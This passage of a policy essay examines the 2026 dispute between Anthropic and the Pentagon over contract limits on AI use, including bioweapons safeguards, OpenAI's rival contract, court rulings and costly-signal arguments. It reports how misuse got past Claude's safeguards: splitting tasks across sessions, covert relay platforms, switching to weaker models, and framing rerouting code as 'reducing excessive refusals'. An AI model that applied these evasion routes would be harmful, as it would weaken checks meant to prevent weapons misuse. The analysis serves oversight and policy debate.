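Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, says in the university's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that "regulation by contract" may be poorly suited to issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. One reason is that a buyer and seller can normally both see whether the goods arrived and worked, but here only the buyer knows what happened.

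A limit that the supplier can't check may still have some force. Government lawyers read contracts, and most officials would rather not breach them. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove two limits that Anthropic couldn't police, which suggests that its officials expected to obey them, although some may simply have objected to the principle. Officials running an illegal weapons programme would care much less about the contract.

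### What the model refuses

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. Claude's tendency to decline certain requests is part of the model itself, so a copy on an isolated network keeps it without any action by Anthropic.

However, the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a different version of Claude from the one the public uses. Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, includes a firm rule against helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so it doesn't show that the rule applies to Claude Gov. Anthropic may well have trained Claude Gov to follow the rule anyway. The complaint says that Claude Gov models undergo "rigorous safety testing", but its description of them doesn't mention biological weapons. Anthropic could say in one sentence whether the rule applies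 to Claude Gov, without revealing anything secret.

Even if Claude Gov has the rule, it can only judge a request by what the user tells it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its commercial service, describes an Iranian user who was building malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the user split the work into smaller tasks across several sessions.

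A secret government laboratory might not need to trick the model. The same report cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. Scientists in that position could describe their work to Claude honestly and still be wrong about its purpose.

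A refusal on a classified network also alerts nobody at Anthropic. The user can rephrase the request or try another company's model.

### Filters and account monitoring

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic introduced protections with Claude Opus 4 that were narrowly aimed at preventing help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has since added stronger safeguards to its most capable public models. These safeguards restrict a wide range of "dual-use" biology, meaning research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends.

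Filters can run on a classified network too. According to thezvi, whose account relies partly on private sources, Anthropic's Pentagon deployment had its own filters, as well as trained refusals and engineers who worked alongside the customer. If the filters ran inside the network and sent any alerts to the customer, this account is compatible with the court's finding that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. In that case, the Pentagon would hold the only record of what the filters caught.

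To monitor accounts, a developer has to see who is asking and what else they have asked. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, for all kinds of violations (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). It can't monitor accounts on a network it cannot see into. The Pentagon can monitor its own users, but that does little to check work the Pentagon itself has approved.

### Five biological cases on the civilian service

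The September report includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic could see a great deal in these cases, so they are a good test of what a developer can learn under favourable conditions.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. They appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform hid their requests by using a service that stores no data.

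Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models, which refused less often. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

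In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mainly clerical. The case is decent evidence that filters can limit the harm even when they don't stop the user.

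The filters did not stop the third project. A reseller's customer had the more capable Opus 5 draft a full grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and dosing. The proposal was about orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, and the genes they use to disable the immune system. Its stated focus was weakening a virus by deleting one of these genes, but a scientist could also use that knowledge to choose which gene to keep or strengthen.

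The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can harm people but cannot spread between them. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. Painkillers were a stated goal, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyse. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The filters let most of this through because Anthropic designed them to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, whereas a government laboratory would employ experts and might be interested in new weapons.

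### Why Anthropic could not settle intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Each suspicious sign had a possible innocent explanation. A scientist who uses a false account may be designing a weapon, or may just want a good model that isn't sold in their country. The bird flu work could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help somebody make one.

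Anthropic said it issued the bans in the two toxin cases because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. Those restrictions are much easier to apply than a ban on weapons work, because Anthropic only has to establish where the user is. It can't rely on location with the Pentagon. It would have to show what a project was for, which it could not do in these five cases even with access to the messages.

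Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that filters are not enough, and that developers also need to verify users and their institutions and keep enough data to spot misuse. The Pentagon would easily pass an identity check, which would not show what a government laboratory was using the model for. The Pentagon is also very unlikely to let a supplier keep its classified prompts.

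### OpenAI's rival design

OpenAI tried to solve the problem with technical control. Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand on 27 February, then announced hours later that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The list does not include biological weapons.

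The contract wording that OpenAI published is weaker than the list. It lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive asks for "appropriate" human judgment, which is not obviously the same as human control, so the directive may not trigger the ban.

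OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing those laws and policies later. The published wording supports this for the directive, which it cites by date. The sentence about human control has no date, so a future official could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

The original wording on surveillance also relied on existing law, ruling out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Altman described the deal as "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept, and OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. The new text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security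 Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

This was an improvement, because purchased data was the gap that worried the ACLU most. But the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave room for an agency to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* notes that sceptics thought the amended wording was vague enough to permit surveillance. In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so the public had to trust Altman, Trump and Hegseth to do the right thing.

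OpenAI's better argument is that its control over the system will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. It says it will provide the model only through the cloud, operate and update its own filters, and involve cleared engineers and safety researchers. If that is true, OpenAI can do what Anthropic told the court it could not. OpenAI also says that other developers relied mainly on usage policies, which is hard to reconcile with thezvi's description of Anthropic's safeguards.

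The announcement doesn't explain how this would work on a classified network. The Pentagon might insist on testing each updated filter first, as it does with new versions of Claude. OpenAI's cleared staff could read only a small sample of the prompts. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cites the Pentagon's claim that more than 1.3 million of its employees had generated tens of millions of AI prompts in five months. Most of those were presumably unclassified, but even a small share would be too many for a few engineers to check.

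Keeping the model in the cloud is also a stronger safeguard against drones than against biological weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy of the model on the device itself. Anthropic had judged a cloud-only arrangement inadequate, perhaps because a model in a data centre can still choose targets for a weapon somewhere else. A scientist redesigning a pathogen can use the model over an internet connection, so keeping it in the cloud doesn't help unless OpenAI's filters catch the request.

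A developer that controls the servers also cannot take back work the model has already done. In Mali, according to Anthropic's September report, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used other models and ran on local computers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the system.

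OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it could presumably keep a filter on dangerous pathogen research even without a contract clause about biology. The Pentagon could object that the research was lawful, and the published terms do not specify whose position would prevail.

### What the contract records show

The documents that The Intercept obtained in September confirm part of OpenAI's account. The 27 February version of its contract provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations. It also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it, so it could describe strong checks or almost none. The xAI and Google documents contain no such section, but that proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

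The most awkward document is a contract version labelled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes its description of "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

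OpenAI says this was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't include it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

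The records are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the wording. They don't show that OpenAI agreed. The denials are specific, and governments sometimes release the wrong file. But neither side gave The Intercept the final version, which would settle the question. The 27 February contract has the same heading about mission models, but the text beneath it is blacked out.

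Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". She may be right, but the phrase could also describe something like Claude Gov. A model could answer nearly every question about airstrikes and still refuse to help make a virus more contagious. The document does not specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, and for biological weapons that matters more than how often the model refuses overall.

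Congress apparently knows little more than the public. Warren wrote that by July the Pentagon had disclosed only that its new contracts with eight AI companies allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full text of the contracts and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Without the text, legislators can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to the contracts' limits.

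### Who could check a secret laboratory

A restriction on biology could have some effect even if Anthropic does not read classified prompts. Anthropic could supply Claude Gov with a filter for a short list of activities, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. The filter would run inside the Pentagon's network and send alerts to cleared inspectors who do not answer to the laboratory. The inspectors could then look at the whole project, including its budget, experiments and the people in charge, and judge its purpose far better than Anthropic could from prompts alone.

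The outside review panel required by the contract could also receive the filter's alerts. The contract would have to bar the Pentagon from switching the filter off without telling the panel. Some alerts would be false, so the panel would need enough biologists to deal with them quickly.

As with outside review, a laboratory could avoid the filter by leaving Claude out of the project. The Pentagon could make that harder by requiring the same filter on every model its biologists use. No single developer can impose such a requirement through its own contract.

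## Did the refusal change what the military can do?

Nine weeks after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon announced that it had eight other suppliers for its classified networks, all for "lawful operational use". So the refusal did not keep AI out of any lawful military task for long. Its indirect effects were larger. It probably helped get better wording on surveillance into a rival's contract, and it led to two court rulings that affect how much the next developer risks by refusing.

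### Who replaced Claude

Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, describes a Pentagon trial to find a substitute for Claude, in which 25 of the department's "power users" compared models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A senior official said the trial began in early March, three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

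The wider awards came on 1 May. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive networks. The Pentagon said it wanted a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier, which it had just experienced.

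The switch was less complete than the announcement implied. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details, and Oracle joined only later that day. OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*, and the agreements extended these to everyday operations. Several of the eight are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models that compete with Claude, so the realistic replacements were the three developers in the March trial.

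Claude stayed in use for at least six months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. In September Michael said 90% of the classified workload had moved, which would leave about a tenth still running on Claude.

No official seems to have said publicly whether the substitutes are as good. Michael's 90% figure measures where the work went, not how well the new models do it. Hegseth had praised Claude while threatening to drop it, which suggests he expected to lose some quality and thought the loss acceptable.

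There is some evidence that parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was releasing for defensive cybersecurity work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around mid-April that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA belongs to the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently installing an Anthropic model while the rest was under orders to remove the company's models.

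Civilian agencies also lost Claude, although they had no part in the dispute over weapons. According to the court, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile issued stop-work orders. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, announced that it would disable its version of Claude. Anthropic meant its refusal to prevent misuse by the military, but the government's decision to cut off civilian agencies also interrupted the use of Claude in public health. A court injunction in March let those agencies return to Claude. That spring, MeriTalk described Anthropic as excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with everyone else.

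### What would have happened if Anthropic had signed

Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, so Anthropic's two exceptions applied to nearly all the military's use of such models on classified networks. If Anthropic had signed in February, the exceptions would have ended and the Pentagon would have used Claude for all lawful purposes. Because it refused, the Pentagon is using other companies' models for lawful purposes instead. On paper, the military can do much the same things either way.

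The refusal mainly affected OpenAI's contract. OpenAI announced its deal on the night of the deadline, while Anthropic's two exceptions were in the news, and strengthened the wording on surveillance within days. If Anthropic had quietly accepted "all lawful uses" a week earlier, OpenAI probably would not have needed to ask for that amendment, and the Pentagon probably would not have agreed to it.

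In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor, and before the deal was amended. But if he was right about the technical safeguards, the amended wording is most of what the public gained from the refusal.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the closest precedent, and enough time has passed to see what followed. After its employees petitioned, Google said it would not renew its contract, which expired in March 2019. It also published AI Principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

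The work continued without Google. Palantir took over much of it and built the Maven Smart System, to which it later added Claude. Anthropic, which was founded by people worried about AI safety, thus had its model in the successor to the project that Google's staff had thought too dangerous to work on.

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In the replacement text, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it rules out no category of weapon. Google is now one of the eight companies supplying the classified networks.

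The withdrawal slowed the military down. It may also have discouraged other companies from taking similar work for a few years, though that is hard to measure. It did not prevent AI-assisted targeting. It also left distrust, some of which is visible in Michael's demand for the same terms from everyone.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which wanted to stay and keep two limits, whereas Google left a project altogether under pressure from its staff. But both companies were trying to prevent something the customer could get elsewhere.

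### How much can one refusal prevent?

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the Pentagon will ask for a use that Anthropic bars, and a 95% chance that a rival will agree if Anthropic refuses. The refusal prevents the use only if the Pentagon asks and no rival agrees, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The inputs are invented, so the result is only an illustration.

If there are three rivals, and each independently has an even chance of refusing the same terms as Anthropic, all three refuse with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. The chance of preventing the use then rises to 0.02 × 0.125, or 0.25%, which is still only one case in 400. Each additional rival makes it easier for the Pentagon to find a willing supplier, and it needs only one.

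| What the rivals do | Chance that none of them agrees | Chance of preventing the use |
|---|---|---|
| Some rival agrees 95% of the time | 5% | 0.1% |
| Three rivals decide separately, each with a 50% chance of refusing | 12.5% | 0.25% |
| Six rivals decide separately, each with a 50% chance of refusing | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Three rivals decide together, with a 50% chance of refusing | 50% | 1% |
| A law binds every supplier, and they obey it | 100% | 2% |

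In the fourth row, the three rivals are no more principled than before, but because they act together, the chance of preventing the use quadruples. One developer's refusal prevents the use only if every other developer refuses too. A developer that wants to stop a use should therefore put much of its effort into getting other developers, or Congress, to adopt the same limit.

Competitors who agree not to sell on certain terms may break antitrust law, and the government could still find a supplier outside the group. A laboratory can also download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, without needing a supplier's agreement. A statute avoids most of these problems because it restricts the customer as well as the sellers.

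The calculation also leaves out several things that could matter more than the 0.1%, the first of which is delay. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon more than six months, and during that time anyone who wanted a barred use had to wait for a substitute or break the contract. The delay matters little if the use is coming anyway, but it could matter a lot if a model becomes reliable in the meantime or an election changes who is in charge.

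The refusal could also change the 95% itself. The public and the staff of rival companies learned from it that such limits existed and that the Pentagon wanted them removed. Employees at OpenAI and Google then backed Anthropic in court, and OpenAI tightened its contract. If the publicity made rivals even a little less willing to agree, the refusal achieved more than the calculation suggests. But a rival that watched Hegseth try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor might become more willing to agree, and a developer that has left the classified networks can no longer argue for caution from inside.

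The size of the harm also matters. If the barred use would kill a million people, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save a thousand lives on average, which would justify losing a very large contract. This reasoning is much more persuasive for biological weapons than for most things the Pentagon might do with a chatbot. But it works only if the laboratory needs the model, and expert staff might manage without it.

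For biology, the 95% probably depends on how the laboratory presents its request. A rival would be very unlikely to help with an openly offensive weapon, which is a crime, and its model might well refuse even if the company did not notice. But if the laboratory described the work as biodefence and the government's lawyers had approved it, most suppliers on "lawful operational use" terms would have little reason to refuse. Anthropic's refusal would then change the outcome only if the other suppliers had the same rule about dangerous pathogens.

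### Two statutes and two rulings

Whether other developers also refuse depends partly on what the government may do to them in response. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. It won the first case and lost the second.

The first law is section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military computer systems open to attack. The law covers only sabotage and subversion by "an adversary", and Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

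On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memorandum, which she noted was written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The record did not address what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. By then the government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining reason was that officials did not trust the company, largely because of its public criticism.

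Lin therefore found that the measures violated the First Amendment by retaliating for speech, and that the government had denied Anthropic the advance notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. She struck down the designation under section 3252, along with Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

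Joel Thayer had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that national security should not end a judge's review, but argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Lin had already answered part of this objection by finding no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond the written limits. Uncertainty about how a future model will behave is harder to answer, and it decided the second case.

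That case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which is broader. Congress allows only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to hear challenges under the act. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

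On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that the 2018 act refers to the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The act does not require an adversary or a bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

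Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off or alter a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during an operation. Given that risk, the majority thought Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor.

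The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It held that any error over the missing notice had done no harm, because Anthropic had since received the government's materials, replied to them and lost.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson noted that "manipulate" appears in the statute alongside terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read the list as covering deliberate subversion and deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would likewise have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

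Henderson has the better argument on the text. Every AI developer shapes its next model through training, and nobody can fully predict what the model will do. If that is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Secretary can exclude almost any developer and keep the ones that agree with him. The majority could reasonably reply that Anthropic was different because it had announced which uses it opposed, so it was more likely to train a future model to refuse them. But a company secretly planning to do that would have been better off signing the contract.

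The two rulings conflict less than reported. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, and Lin was also judging much harsher measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business. The rulings are harder to reconcile on motive, because Hegseth made both designations in the same week over the same dispute. It would be strange if one was punishment for criticism and the other concerned only a contract term.

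For now, civilian agencies may buy Claude and military contractors may do other business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors supply. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and no settlement or new contract talks seem to have become public by early December.

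Even a complete victory for Anthropic in court would not make the two exceptions binding on the Pentagon. When Lin first blocked the government's measures in March, she wrote that her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other providers (Lin, 2026), and her final ruling left it free to choose its suppliers. The litigation is about how much a developer can lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

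A developer that wanted a clause on biological weapons would also have to consider whether the Pentagon could call it a security risk. The Pentagon would look foolish doing so if the clause only asked it to obey the Biological Weapons Convention. But if the clause banned all work that makes pathogens more dangerous, officials could say that a model trained to follow it might fail during an outbreak, and under the majority's reading, the company's good intentions would not be a defence.

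### Rules for every supplier

The dispute did not soften the Pentagon's policy. Officials had until early July to carry out Hegseth's January memorandum, and the May agreements with eight suppliers suggest they were following it. Because those suppliers reached agreements, they cannot all have objected as strongly as Anthropic did.

Unlike Anthropic, Congress could still set limits that bind the Pentagon whichever company made the model. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, for example, would do this, which puts it in the last row of the table. Even a weak statute might prevent more than a strict clause in one supplier's contract, as long as somebody checks that the military obeys the law.

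The July defence bill would protect companies from designation if they decline contract terms. The September ruling made that protection much more valuable, provided the bill covers the 2018 act as well as section 3252. The bill would make it safer for a second or third developer to refuse alongside the first, but it would not restrict anything the military does with AI.

Both proposals come from a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither is about biology. Anthropic's refusal brought those two subjects to Congress. Congress has not taken up AI in military pathogen research in the same way, perhaps because no company has yet refused a contract over it.

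## Does refusing a contract make safety claims more believable?

Other suppliers were ready to replace Anthropic, so its refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI. Outsiders may still have learned something about Anthropic from it. Every large AI developer claims to care about safety, which is easy to do, but turning down the Pentagon under threat of a blacklisting could badly hurt a company's business.

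### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that gives observers evidence of the actor's sincerity because an insincere actor would be less willing to accept the loss it brings. If sincere and insincere developers were equally willing to lose a contract, observers would learn nothing about a developer's sincerity from seeing it lose one, however much money was involved.

Suppose that a sincere developer is one that would accept a serious loss to avoid what it considers a serious harm, while an insincere one talks about safety mainly to win customers, staff or favourable laws. An observer who has no idea which kind Anthropic is might start at 50%. Suppose also that 80% of sincere developers would refuse a lucrative contract over a safety limit, and that 20% of insincere ones would too, perhaps because they want the publicity or misjudge the customer. The chance that a developer that refuses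 is sincere is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, or 80%.

If 80 of 100 sincere developers and 20 of 100 insincere ones refuse a contract, 80 of the 100 refusals come from sincere developers. These percentages are illustrative, as are those below for developers' behavior. Nobody has measured how often insincere AI companies turn down military contracts.

Suppose a developer insists on a ban on biological weapons and the customer does not mind. Nearly every developer would do this, since it loses them no business and looks good. If 95% of sincere developers and 85% of insincere ones would insist, the observer's estimate that the developer is sincere rises only to 95 / (95 + 85), or about 53%.

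With the same numbers, failing to ask for the ban would be stronger evidence about a developer's sincerity than asking for it. Only 5 of the 100 sincere developers and 15 of the 100 insincere ones would leave it out, so the estimated chance that a developer without the ban is sincere would fall to 25%. It would be unfair to apply that figure to Anthropic, because a ban may have stayed in its Pentagon terms without anyone mentioning it, and a sincere developer could reasonably decide that the law already covers the matter.

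So observers learn much from a bioweapons clause only when the customer resists it. If the Pentagon had refused to sign such a clause and Anthropic had walked away, the 80% calculation would apply. But the Pentagon would be most likely to resist a clause banning all work that makes pathogens more dangerous, which would also block some useful defensive research. A developer should choose a clause for what it prevents, not for how impressive a fight over it would look, even though a sensible clause may earn it no credit.

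Observers also have to know about the refusal. If Anthropic has ever quietly declined a contract over biological weapons, that may have been admirable, but it can't have made the public trust the company more.

### What Anthropic knew it could lose

A loss is good evidence of sincerity only if the developer expected it, and Anthropic did. In its complaint, Anthropic quotes a Pentagon source who told reporters in mid-February that the department would make sure the company would "pay a price". In his ultimatum on 24 February, Hegseth threatened to cut the company off from the Pentagon and every other federal agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amodei refused two days later.

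The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, while investors valued the company at $380 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *In its fight with the Pentagon*. A company of that size might give up $200 million for the good publicity alone. The blacklisting was a far bigger threat. Kahn wrote that it "could eviscerate Anthropic's growth" just as the company was considering going public.

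Hegseth's threat therefore made the refusal much better evidence for Anthropic's safety claims. If he had simply let the contract lapse, a cynic could have called the refusal advertising that required little sacrifice.

Amodei may have thought that Hegseth was bluffing, which would make the expected loss smaller. But Anthropic kept to its two exceptions after 27 February, when the threat was clearly real and Michael was still sending draft wording. By then Amodei had taken his stand in public and would have looked foolish backing down, so the weeks of holding out are weaker evidence than they first appear. They are still some evidence, since many companies have accepted looking foolish to save their business.

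### The bill

When Anthropic sued, three of its executives described the damage in sworn statements, which Reuters summarised in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published by The Standard. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public sector business, expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and anticipated Pentagon work. He had projected annual public sector revenue of more than $500 million in 2026, and said it could shrink substantially or disappear if defence contractors cut ties. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated that the government's actions could reduce Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

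Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave examples from outside the military:

| What happened | Amount |
|---|---|
| A partner moved a Food and Drug Administration project to a rival's model | More than $100 million in expected revenue |
| The dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| A customer paused a contract | $15 million |
| A financial technology company halved its contract | $5 million |

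Together these come to roughly $300 million if none overlap, and most of that was business Anthropic still hoped to win. Smith also said more than 100 business customers had contacted the company to express "deep fear, confusion and doubt".

Anthropic had a strong motive to make the damage sound severe, because to get an injunction it had to persuade a judge that it would suffer irreparable harm. Four days earlier, Amodei had assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing what the Pentagon's letter legally covered and Rao was guessing how nervous customers would react to it, but each statement also suited its audience. Smith's examples are the most useful evidence because they describe particular deals that had already gone wrong.

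Judge Lin's findings in March were more modest than Rao's forecast. She found that three deals had collapsed soon after the blacklisting and other potential partners had delayed talks, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who thought a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. The story appeared on 26 March, the day Lin blocked most of the government's measures. By 6 April the government had told her court it had restored access to Anthropic's products and directed contractors to reinstate them, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic blacklisting blocked for now*. So some of the losses were temporary, though the appeals court left the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude in place.

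In October, Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Reuters reported no figure. The warning is much weaker than the "multiple billions" Anthropic had described to a judge, and a company that had already lost billions would have trouble telling investors that losses were only possible. The most likely explanation is that the injunction worked and most customers calmed down.

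Anthropic also warned in the prospectus of harm that is harder to quantify. The dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. The company also told investors that powerful politicians had criticized its public positions, but that it expects to continue its advocacy. It listed possible consequences such as investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

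That last statement is itself a small costly signal, since some investors will pay less for shares in a company that keeps annoying the president. The signal is small because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages.

The Commerce Department's June restrictions on exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were probably not a result of the company's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. The company mentions the episode alongside the Pentagon dispute as an example of government action that could hurt it, but Reuters' account does not connect the restrictions to the refusal.

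### What Anthropic gained

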